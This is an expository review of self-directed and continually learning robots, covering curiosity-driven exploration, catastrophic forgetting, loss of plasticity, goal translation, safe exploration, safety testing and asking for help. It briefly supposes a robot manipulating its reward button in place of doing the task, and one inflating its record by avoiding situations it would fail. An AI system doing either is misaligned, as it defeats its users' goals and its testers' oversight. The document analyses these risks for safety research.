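The robot pushes the ball because its predictions are improving only in that activity. If it sought out its largest errors, it would by now be watching the static, and it would never stop because static has no pattern to learn. If it tried to keep its errors small, it would look at the wall. Once its errors for the ball level off, perhaps at 0.1, its learning progress there drops to zero and it turns to something else.

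The comparison works only if the robot keeps a separate record of errors for each activity. If it pooled its errors, switching from the static to the wall would lower the error from 0.5 to 0, which would look like more progress than it had made with the ball. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that some earlier systems had this flaw, which would encourage a robot to keep switching between activities. So a robot that directs its own learning this way also needs categories of activity, and here it forms them itself.

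In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot was in a room with a toy that responded to sound. At some pitches the toy moved at random, at others it stood still, and at others it jumped to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance to the toy. After about 250 actions, the program split its experiences into two groups for the first time. It split them by pitch, although nothing in its input marked pitch as different from wheel speed. The robot then practised mostly with the pitches that made the toy jump to it, where the distance was always about zero. Later it moved on to the pitches that kept the toy still, where the distance depended on how the robot drove. It spent little time on the pitches that made the toy move at random.

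Over 100 runs, the robot's predictions for the stationary toy levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than those of a robot that acted at random, and they were slightly more accurate. In a typical run, it was behind for about the first 3,000 actions because it was still working on the easy case. However, random action is a weak baseline. Someone who knew how the toy worked could have restricted the robot to the useful pitches from the start, so the result supports self-direction only where no such person is available.

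Oudeyer and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO, which they placed on a baby's play mat with some toys. It could turn its head, bash things with a leg and crouch to bite, but it couldn't walk. Five numbers specified each action. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) mentions a second robot on the mat that acted as an adult teacher. The AIBO began with situations that were easy to learn and gradually moved to harder ones, avoiding those in which it could learn nothing. The researchers estimated that 34 days of experience would have filled about 230 megabytes, so storage would not have prevented a much longer trial.

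An orderly progression from easy to hard doesn't establish that the robot learned anything useful. Oudeyer and colleagues avoided judging the robot by its performance on preset tasks, because their method is meant to work without any. Baldassarre, Lord and colleagues (2019), in *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations and Solving Extrinsic Tasks*, addressed this problem by letting an agent explore freely and giving it tasks only afterwards, so that its success on the tasks measured what it had learned.

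Baldassarre and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated flat world of coloured shapes. During a free phase, the agent estimated how likely each action was to succeed on each object. It then had to restore an arrangement of objects after someone had shuffled them. Intrinsic motivation helped in the free phase. But the researchers had supplied the actions, such as moving an object or changing its colour, and the ability to recognise success. The agent was mostly learning probabilities, which is closer to estimating $\beta$ than to forming a new category. The two-phase test is probably more valuable than this result.

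### Building new states and actions from old ones

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith used the term "representational redescription" for the human ability to form new representations from existing ones. Doncieux and colleagues adopted it to describe how a robot would build the states and actions for each task by repeatedly transforming the ones it already has.

They define an action as a triplet $\{\pi, \hat R, t_{max}\}$, made up of a policy that uses simpler actions, a test of whether the robot has reached the goal, and a time limit after which the action counts as a failure. "Turn 90 degrees" might consist of a rule for running the wheels, a check of the robot's heading and a limit of five seconds. The robot can then use this action as a single step in "leave the room", which can itself become a step in a longer action.

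It is hard for a robot to start learning which features matter, because it first needs to see things happen, and an arm that moves at random hardly ever touches anything. *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) describes a European project that divided the work among modules, each of which produces something that a later module needs.

One early module learned which parts of a scene would move when pushed. It divided a three-dimensional picture into small patches and predicted whether pushing each one would have an effect. The robot then pushed a patch, and the module compared the scene before and after and added the result to its training data. The researchers used two physical robots, a Baxter and a PR2. On a toy workbench with three movable cars, the predictions began to make sense after about 50 pushes. With other actions, the same method found objects to lift and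 buttons to press.

The cleaning robot could use a very similar method. After enough gentle pushes, it could learn what curtains look like and stop testing each one by touch. This counts as a new representation because the robot would now describe differently patches of the scene that it had treated alike. But the designers supplied the push and the test for movement, so they had already chosen the distinction between things that move and things that don't. The robot worked out how to recognise that distinction by sight.

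Another module compressed camera images into a short description for a task in which an arm had to touch a button. It trained one part of the description to predict which action had led from one image to the next. This part captures the arm's position, because the actions move the arm, but it leaves out the button, so the module trained another part to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. A simulated arm that learned the task from this description earned an average reward of 4.90, compared with 4.92 when it received the true positions and 4.78 when it worked directly from pixels. With enough practice, the arm did nearly as well from pixels, but it learned faster from this description than from the other descriptions learned without labels. With images from a physical Baxter robot, the researchers checked only how closely the description tracked the hand's position, and the correlation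 averaged 0.82.

DREAM also built up collections of actions. A search in simulation found about 14,500 different ways to throw a ball, compared with about 1,100 from the same number of random attempts. On the physical robot, only 8 of 50 trials needed a correction, and one correction was enough each time. The researchers then trained a network to generate more throws, so that if an obstacle blocked an underhand throw, the robot could try an overhand one.

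The most interesting categories came from the memory module, which recorded the situations in which each piece of knowledge had been useful. While a Baxter robot learned to put objects into baskets, the module formed groups that people could interpret as "within reach", "out of reach" and "on the wrong side, so change hands". The last group depends on the robot's own body and task, as Stoytchev and Sutton would lead us to expect.

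However, DREAM did not direct its own development. Doncieux and colleagues had planned a component to choose which module to run next, but the system they tested did not include it.

### Categories that a robot can plan with

A frozen language model can pick up the layout of a grid from its context and still fail to use it for anything else. To avoid this, a robot can derive its categories from the skills it will use in its plans. The roboticist George Konidaris and colleagues take this approach in their work on learning symbols for planning.

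A plan works if each skill leaves the world in a state where the next skill can start. Suppose a robot can open a door and drive through a doorway. It tries both skills many times, records when they succeed and trains a classifier to recognise the situations in which driving through works. That classifier now serves as the symbol "door open", even if nobody has named it. The robot can then work out, without trying the two skills in sequence, that opening the door makes driving through possible. It forms no symbol for the door's colour, because colour affects neither skill.

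An earlier method for building abstract representations, which researchers had tested on physical robots, started from a fixed set of known actions. Doncieux and colleagues point out that a robot using this method needs skills before it can form symbols. If the robot has no skill that treats curtains and walls differently, it has no reason to form a symbol for the difference.

In some recent versions, a language or vision model proposes the predicates, which are statements such as "the door is open" that can be true or false. This could greatly reduce the robot's trial and error, since people have already written about most distinctions that matter in a home. The robot can still acquire representations its designers never specified, but it is a weaker example of development through the robot's own activity because the new category comes from a model trained by people.

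### Revising what the robot learns about

*Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (Su, 2026) proposes a robot that can change almost any part of its own learning problem. The robot looks for signs that its current description is inadequate, such as repeated errors or objects that fit no category. A "thinking" module then selects what to revise: the input features, the output categories, the learning model or a routine of actions. The robot gathers evidence, tries the revision and keeps it only if it passes a check.

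Su tested this in four simulated experiments, each run 30 times. In the first, the robot had to tell bananas, apples, cups and bottles apart by shape and size, and it could add colour, texture, position or weight. In the second, it knew apples, bananas and cups, and then oranges appeared. The third involved setting a washing machine to quick-wash mode.

| What the robot could revise | Measure | No revision | Random revision | Su's method |
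|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Recognition accuracy | 41.9% | 70.4% | 84.5% |
| Output categories | Correct new category formed | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Action routine | Task completed | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |

The fourth experiment tested the thinking module itself. With practice, it came to select useful evidence in 96.5% of cases, compared with 27.2% for a version that did not learn from its results.

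Simple trial and error did as well as Su's method on the washing machine. It also replaced the original 13-action routine with one of four actions, in slightly fewer attempts, although 29% of them failed. The original routine's complete failure is also hard to interpret, because Su's method derived the shorter routine from earlier successful runs.

These experiments are more relevant than most because they include frozen robots. But the frozen robots could not have succeeded, since a classifier with three categories can't label an orange correctly and a robot restricted to shape and size can't use colour. A frozen robot trained on all six features from the start would have been a stronger comparison. Su had already listed the four extra features, so this would have taken no more foresight than the experiment itself. The self-revising robot was choosing from that list, which is useful but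 doesn't help if the feature it needs isn't on it.

### The missing comparison with engineers

Nearly all these experiments took place in small settings that the researchers knew well, such as a play mat, a toy workbench or a few simulated rooms. SAIL's corridors were the most natural setting, and Weng and Zhang report that the robot also navigated outdoors. But none of these developing robots worked in settings as open as the 124 sites where Nguyen and colleagues tested frozen models.

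None of these studies gave the same unforeseen situations to both a self-directed robot and one that engineers kept updating. Oudeyer and colleagues compared their robot with random choice and with a search for large errors. Blank and colleagues compared two ways of training a network. Su's frozen robots come closest, but no engineer was allowed to look at their mistakes and add oranges to the list.

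A fair test of self-directed development could start with three copies of a cleaning robot that had never encountered a curtain. People who did not build the robot would choose the test buildings. One copy's representations would stay fixed after the broadest training its makers could afford. A second would receive updates from engineers who had seen recordings of its failures, and a third would explore and form its own categories. The researchers would record the errors, damage and hours of human work for each copy.

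Even if the third robot did best, this could be because it formed new categories or because it chose its own experiences. A fourth copy that formed its own categories from lessons a teacher picked would separate these two explanations. SAIL was already a robot of this kind. It learned the corridors from about ten guided walks, and it would be useful to know how many it would have needed if it had chosen the routes itself.

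## What can go wrong when a robot keeps learning

A cleaning robot that explores a building and forms its own categories could be worse at the end of the trial than at the start. It might forget how to dock with its charger while learning about curtains, or pull down a curtain rail while finding out what curtains do. A robot that keeps its weights frozen and only re-estimates its load or the slipperiness of the floor avoids most of these problems, which come mainly from lasting changes to what a robot has learned. Some arise only when the robot changes its categories or chooses its own experiments.

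### New training overwrites old skills

Different skills in a neural network share weights, so many of the weights that help a robot stack bowls also help it fold towels. If the robot then trains only on towels, training adjusts every weight to reduce the towel error, regardless of the effect on bowl stacking. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

How much damage a change does depends on which weights it affects. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation. If the weights $\theta$ suit the old task well, a small change $\Delta$ raises the old error to about

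$$L_{old}(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_{old}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta,$$

where $F$ measures how sensitive the old task is to each weight. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 100 and another has 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the old error, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.00005. Training on the new task alone gives no reason to prefer the second.

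A further round of training on robot actions alone badly damaged NEO-VLA, whose robustness to changed surroundings was among the best results for broad training. Fan and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the model could no longer produce valid text and succeeded in only 10.7% of attempts in RoboTwin's randomized scenes. When they mixed in general data, such as questions about pictures, it succeeded in 69.4%. Of its scores on five tests of image understanding, one rose and none fell by more than 1.5 percentage points.

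The comparison covers a single round of training, not a series of tasks, and it doesn't prove that losing language caused the failures in randomized scenes. The language loss and the failures could both result from the same damage to the model's visual representation. This is worrying for a robot that keeps learning, because its own experience consists almost entirely of actions and camera images, so someone has to supply the general data.

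Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on one task after another with physical robot arms. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps, after the model had been trained on all five one-armed tasks. The first column instead gives the scores of five separate models, each trained on one task.

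| Task, in training order | Separate models | One after another | One after another, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Press a button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold a towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push a box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Replay means mixing some old recordings into the new training. Zhu and colleagues kept about 100 recordings, shared equally among the tasks learned so far, and took a fifth of the training batches from them. Even ten recordings prevented almost all forgetting. Storage is no obstacle at this scale, since all 4,000 recordings in the study took up only 35 gigabytes.

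The proportion of old recordings used in training must be chosen carefully, however. When only one batch in twenty came from old recordings, the earlier tasks lost about 21 points on average. When half did, the model retained old skills very well but learned new ones less well. Alternating between one-armed and two-armed tasks also caused trouble, because training on one arm taught the model to suppress the other. The researchers fixed this by replaying old recordings more often and favouring the two-armed ones. They also found that learning went better when one part of the representation, the numerical scale for the robot's movements, was frozen as it was for the first task.

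Some studies in simulation found much less forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that with replay of 2% of the old data, $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1.5 lost 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks trained from scratch. Without replay, the large models also forgot heavily, but they had kept part of what they seemed to lose. $\pi_0$ regained its best performance on a forgotten task with roughly a tenth of the original training or less, whereas a small network often needed more training than it had the first time. Swapping parts between versions of $\pi_0$ showed that most of the forgetting came from the part that interprets images and instructions, and less from the part that computes movements.

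Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting even without replay. Their VLA model learned from its own attempts in simulation, with a reward for each success, which is called on-policy reinforcement learning. They also restricted the changes to the network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a table of weights $W_0$ alone and adds a correction,

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million weights. With the rank of 32 that Hu and colleagues used, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the success rate rose from 57% to 81%, while success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points. That drop grew to 78.7 points when the robot learned from demonstrations instead of its own attempts, and to 40.9 points when LoRA was removed. A much smaller network also forgot more and ended with a success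 rate of 13%. The full method still worked over a sequence of 30 tasks.

This stability comes with limits on what a robot can learn. Suppose a robot grasps mugs by the handle in 90 attempts out of 100, by the rim in 10 and never from below. Rewards can shift the balance between handle and rim, but they can't reinforce a grasp the robot never tries. A demonstration can teach the grasp from below directly, but it changes the network more. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the models already succeeded in 19% to 83% of attempts before the new training began. The result is therefore strong evidence that robots can safely refine existing skills, but much weaker evidence that they can learn something quite new.

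Zhu and colleagues think simulated tests understate forgetting for other reasons too. The tasks resemble one another, and the models' original training may have included them. Some studies also calculate the scale for movements from all the tasks in advance, which a robot in use could not do.

Newer methods reduce the problem further. *ACCRUE* (2026) combines a robot model with reinforcement learning that can reuse stored attempts. On one sequence of tasks, its final success rate was 96.1%, compared with 61.1% for ordinary replay. Another option is to give each new task its own add-on module and freeze the rest of the network, but *SPARE* (2026) points out that this prevents later tasks from reusing parts of earlier ones.

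Old recordings can be wrong, and replaying them in better proportions won't fix that. If the town starts recycling yoghurt pots, every replayed recording of a pot going into the general waste teaches the robot the old answer. A person or some part of the robot has to decide which recordings to discard.

### Long training can make a network unable to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks were about equally hard, and the researchers tested the networks only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones didn't affect the scores. The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th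 task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no inner layers, and some did worse.

In another experiment, a simulated ant with eight motorised joints learned to move forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. The ant used PPO, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. It did well until the first change, then got worse with each change.

Dohare and colleagues also kept the friction constant, to check whether the changing floor was to blame. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Continued training might therefore make a robot worse even in a home that never changes.

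Most of the networks' units had gone dormant. A unit computes one number from its inputs and passes it to the next layer. A dormant unit outputs zero for nearly every input, so it contributes almost nothing, and in many networks the training procedure has almost no signal for reviving it. The remaining units had become more alike, so the networks had fewer distinct features to build on when learning something new.

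Continual backpropagation, the remedy Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. After each ordinary training step, it does the following in every inner layer:

1. It updates a running score for each unit's usefulness, $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections.
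2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for example those less than 1,000 updates old.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count. When the count passes one, it selects the unit with the lowest score.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its score and age.

Suppose two units each have outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2, whose absolute values sum to 0.6. If the first unit has an output of 0.5, its current contribution is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. If the second has an output of 0.01, its contribution is only 0.006, so it is more likely to be replaced. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the rest of the network until training changes them. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, about one unit is replaced every 200 updates.

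With continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant largely kept its ability to adapt to new friction. The penalty alone also helped, but when the friction stayed constant, it made the weights so small that the ant couldn't settle on a good way of walking.

The formula gives a low score to a unit that matters only in rare emergencies, because the unit is inactive most of the time. After 1,000 updates without activity, its score has fallen to about 0.004% of what it was.

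 The method could therefore recycle the very units a robot needs when it starts to fall.

Later work has produced mixed results for robots. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, then changed something and let it keep learning from each step as it happened. The table gives each version's highest success rate in per cent. All the learning versions shown used a training rule that limits the size of each update.

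| Change | No further learning | Learning | With continual backpropagation | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg stuck | 6.0 | 96.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Target area moved | 0.0 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 84.8 |
| Slippery floor | 0.0 | 36.8 | 34.4 | 67.6 |

Layer normalization rescales the numbers within a layer to a common range. It did best on two of the three changes, although Dohare and colleagues had found that popular normalization methods made the loss of plasticity worse. Continual backpropagation never reached the highest peak, but it began to recover soonest after the target moved. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Vitchutripop and colleagues made only one change per run and so didn't test whether a network can keep learning through hundreds of changes. They also adapted the usefulness score to a different type of unit.

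The results for robot arms are less encouraging. When the target for pushing a cube moved, the best version reached 78.4% and then fell to around 20% as it kept learning. Each run also gave the robot 1.5 million steps to adapt, which would take almost 21 hours of continuous practice at 20 steps a second.

Other studies suggest that loss of plasticity depends on how the learning is arranged. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks can stay plastic when conditions change gradually, and that most earlier experiments had used abrupt changes. Robots can face both kinds of change, such as gradual motor wear and an abrupt move to a new home. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) removed the loss in several small problems by storing past data and processing it with a transformer,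 the type of network behind most language models. But *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on a fixed set of recordings can reduce a network's ability to adapt later. It proposes copying the behaviour into a partly fresh network before the robot starts learning in use.

It is still unknown whether large VLA models lose plasticity over a working life. Hu and colleagues' longest sequence had 30 tasks, far fewer than the 2,000 in the image experiment, and Dohare and colleagues say the loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. A household robot that learned one new task a day would need about five and a half years to learn 2,000.

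### Goals can lose their meaning

Suppose a family tells its robot to throw away rubbish and keep everything else. The robot's object list includes "flyer" and "photograph". It earns 1 point for throwing away a flyer and loses 5 for throwing away a photograph. The robot then forms its own categories by handling things. Flyers and photographs weigh about the same and bend the same way, so it groups them as "thin sheets" and stops using the old list. The goal is now undefined, because it assigns no value to throwing away a thin sheet.

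The robot could translate the goal using its past experience. If 90 of the last 100 thin sheets were flyers, the expected value of throwing one away is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$, which is positive, so the robot throws away every sheet, including photographs it used to keep. If the penalty for losing a photograph were 20 points instead of 5, the expected value would be $-1.1$ and the robot would keep every flyer. The family asked for neither result. With its new categories, the robot is better at predicting how things bend but worse at deciding what to throw away.

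Finer categories are safer, because "framed photograph" and "loose photograph" both translate easily into "photograph". But they can reveal that the original goal was badly stated. If the robot learns to recognise flyers with a child's drawing on the back, a faithful translation of the goal still counts them as rubbish, and only the family can say whether they meant that.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave this problem a formal treatment. An ontology is the set of states in an agent's model of the world, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may not be well defined. De Blanc proposes a translation $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s$, the probability that it corresponds to each old state $s'$. The value of a new state is then an average of old values:

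$$U_{new}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{old}(s').$$

To find $\phi$, the method looks for a way of translating back and forth that preserves the models' predictions. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ describe the effects of action $x$ in the old and new models, let $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the agent would sense in each state, and let $\psi$ translate from old states to new ones. A good translation satisfies

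$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \quad\text{and}\quad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi,$$

along with the same conditions in the other direction. In words, the agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back and get roughly what the new model predicts. A search program adjusts $\phi$ and $\psi$ to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

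De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that there are five. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions between look alike. The best translation from ten runs matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. As one would hope, the right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position got 0.

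The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a value of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether 0.5 is the right value for the middle.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the sensors and possible actions stay the same. A more basic problem for a household robot is that the translation depends only on how states behave, not on what people call them. If flyers and photographs look and respond alike to the robot, the method can't tell which is which, even if the difference matters to the family.

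A designer could avoid translation by defining the goal through the robot's sensors, such as getting as many presses of a "good" button as possible. The button keeps its meaning when the robot's categories change. But de Blanc objects that such a signal only stands in for what people want, and that the robot may learn to manipulate the signal instead. A robot might find it easier to press the button itself than to sort the paper.

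With a VLA model, the family states its goals in ordinary words, which helps because the words don't depend on the robot's current categories. The robot still has to connect those words to the right objects after each round of learning. NEO-VLA lost its ability to use text after training on actions alone, which suggests that a robot could lose this connection too. The family would then have trouble correcting the robot by talking to it.

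A robot that directs its own learning also raises the question of which goals it should set for itself. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose tying exploration to purposes, which are what the designers or users want from the robot. The robot's internal versions of these purposes, called desires, direct its exploration towards knowledge and skills that should serve people. A robot with the purpose of keeping a home tidy would spend more time learning to open drawers than learning to spin bottles, even if it was making good progress with the bottles.

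Under the framework, a designer has to solve three problems. The robot's desires must match the purpose, so it shouldn't come to want empty floors when the family wants to be able to find its things. The robot must connect the purpose to particular goals, such as putting these shoes on that rack. It also has to choose between desires when they conflict, such as when tidying the nursery would wake the baby. The robot may have to solve the first two problems again each time its categories change.

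### Exploration can do damage

A robot learns most from actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some of those results will be bad. If one exploratory action in 10,000 breaks something and the robot tries 1,000 a day, the chance of at least one breakage is almost 10% each day. Rewarding learning progress doesn't make the robot careful, because it can earn that reward by breaking glasses and getting better at predicting how they break.

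One way to limit the damage is a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The robot may take only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

If $h$ is the distance to the top of a staircase and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, but only at up to 10 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes CBF-RL, which uses such a limit during training. With it, a humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without needing a separate safety filter afterwards.

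The limit protects the robot only from dangers that $h$ represents. If a curtain hangs across the top of the stairs and the map shows no staircase behind it, the calculated distance is wrong and the robot can push through the curtain. Some versions learn the barrier from examples of safe and unsafe situations and leave a wider margin where the estimate is uncertain. That helps with dangers resembling the examples, but a barrier can fail in an unforeseen situation for the same reasons as any other representation.

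Developers can also move the exploration into a simulator or a learned model of the world, where breaking a glass does no harm. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a mistake in such a model may go unnoticed until the physical robot acts on it. As a last resort, a robot can limit the harm from a mistake. SafeFall, another system they describe, predicts when a humanoid is certain to fall and switches to movements that spread the impact and protect its vulnerable parts.

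### Safety tests expire

A safety test measures the robot as it was when it was tested. If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a dangerous failure, its makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below about one in a thousand, they need 3,000 such trials, which take 50 hours at a minute each. A robot that updates its weights every night would change before those trials were finished and would need a new test.

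Testing only what an update seems to affect is cheaper but unreliable, because the same weights serve many skills. Limiting the size of each update also helps less than one might expect. If every nightly update lowered the success rate of an emergency stop by a tenth of a percentage point, no single comparison with the previous night would look alarming, but after 100 nights the rate would be ten points lower. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose measuring each skill against the best level it has ever reached:

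$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_{\tau' \le \tau} a_k(\tau') - a_k(\tau)\Big],$$

where $a_k(\tau)$ is the robot's performance on skill $k$ after update $\tau$. This exposes a slow decline, although an average over many skills can still hide the loss of one.

For skills that matter to safety, they propose a stricter rule that rejects any update that makes a protected skill worse. They know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule. It would address the danger that training discards a rarely used emergency response, but only if someone had put that response on the protected list.

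Nguyen and colleagues also propose trying each update in a simulator or world model before installing it, and keeping a working earlier version to return to. Thousands of simulated trials can run at once, which could make nightly testing practical. But the simulator has to match the robot's present body. If a joint has loosened since it was last measured, an update can pass the simulated test and fail on the real robot. After someone fits a new gripper, they would allow only small corrections to the robot's grasp until the robot had enough experience with the gripper to make the predictions reliable.

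A robot that chooses its own tasks is also hard to judge by its record in use, because it can build up a good record by avoiding situations in which it would fail. Its testers have to choose the situations themselves, including ones the robot has stopped attempting.

A robot's test results can go out of date even if its weights are frozen. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of software agents whose safety training became less effective as they accumulated memories, so a frozen robot with a long memory may need retesting too. Even without a memory, a frozen robot can face conditions its test didn't cover, such as worn brakes or a thicker rug.

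## Limiting where robots work and leaving updates to their makers

Many of the dangers of continued learning arise because each robot changes in its own way and nobody tests the result. People could avoid much of this by keeping robots frozen between updates and making the updates themselves. The arrangement works as a cycle:

1. The makers decide in which conditions the robot may work.
2. The robot detects that it has left those conditions.
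3. It stops or asks a person for help.
4. It sends the makers a recording of what happened.
5. The makers retrain or rewrite the software, using recordings from all their robots.
6. They test the new version.
7. They install it on every robot.

A robot in this cycle keeps adapting, and retraining can give it new representations, but people decide what it learns and when it changes. If the cycle works well enough, robots don't have to direct their own development, even if they do need to adapt and gain new representations.

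### Setting the limits

Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions in which a vehicle is permitted to drive itself its operational design domain (ODD). The standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines the ODD as the conditions for which a driving system is designed, including geography, weather, time of day and road type. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, by day or night, in rain but not snow.

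In California, companies that want to run a full driverless passenger service must disclose their ODDs publicly, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes each company's ODD on its website. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) opposed extending the disclosure rule to pilot services and to later changes to an ODD.

An ODD is a written design envelope, so it can exclude only the conditions that somebody thought to mention. A rule about snow and road types won't keep a car out of a city-wide power cut. Restriction works best where people control the surroundings, as in a warehouse whose owner keeps the floor level and the shelves in place. It is harder in a home. $\pi_{0.5}$ worked well in rooms that were new to it, so its makers could probably allow it in a wide range of rooms, but a household robot that refused every unfamiliar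 object and task would soon be of little use.

### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

A car can check its position against the edge of a permitted area. Whether a camera image is unfamiliar is harder to check. A common method is to pass the image $x$ through an encoder $f$ and measure how far the result lies from the nearest stored example:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert.$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the robot treats the situation as unfamiliar. This fails when the encoder discards a difference that matters. The cleaning robot encodes both walls and curtains as "blocked", so it computes a distance of zero at its first curtain. Because of this state aliasing, neither the detector nor the policy can distinguish the curtain from a wall. False alarms are also common, since new wallpaper can produce a large distance without changing what the robot should do.

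Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared several signals for deciding when a robot should ask for help. Their simulated arm ran a frozen VLA model that looked up similar moments in a store of expert demonstrations. When the arm asked for help, a separately trained network supplied the next action in place of a human expert. The table gives averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

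| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the image is far from the stored ones | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the model's choice of action is spread widely | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When a trained predictor expects a large error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The predictor in the last row had learned to estimate how far the model's action would be from the expert's. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave the model demonstrations of the wrong task so that the predictor would have enough failures to learn from. The predictor did better than image distance with less help, which suggests that a robot should look for likely mistakes rather than novelty. But it works from the model's internal representation, so it can't detect a difference that this representation has lost.

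Robots can also check the results of their actions. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes skills that generate both movements and predictions of their effects, so that a robot can monitor its progress and make a new plan when something goes wrong. If the cleaning robot pushes a blocked patch that it expects to stay put and the patch gives way, the mismatch reveals the curtain even though the range reading looked normal. Because this check comes after the action, it is fine for a gentle push but too late to prevent a fall down a staircase.

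### Knowing when to ask

A robot needs to ask for help often enough to avoid acting on bad guesses, but not so often that it becomes useless. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed KnowNo, a method for setting this threshold. A language model suggests several next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and gives each a confidence score. The list always includes "an option not listed here". The robot discards options that score below a cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

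The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases in which people have marked the right answer. For each case, the engineers calculate a score,

$$\kappa = 1 - \text{confidence in the right option}.$$

Suppose they have 19 practice cases and want the robot to keep the right option in 80% of new ones. They sort the scores and take the 16th smallest, say 0.7, as the cut-off. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. The score of a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions below, between or above the 19 old scores, so it has a 16 in 20 chance of being no higher than the cut-off. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.05, the robot keeps only the plastic one and goes ahead.

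The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues calculated that a robot doing a kitchen task would need help in 67% of cases with one language model and in 86% with a weaker one. When a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials and succeeded in 74%, close to the target of 75%. Without help, it succeeded in 38%.

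The guarantee has conditions that matter in unforeseen situations. New cases must come from the same source as the practice cases, so the guarantee covers only the design envelope. The text given to the language model must also describe every relevant object. If the robot's vision doesn't register that a bowl is metal, nothing prompts the robot to ask about it. The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, it selected a correct step in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks.

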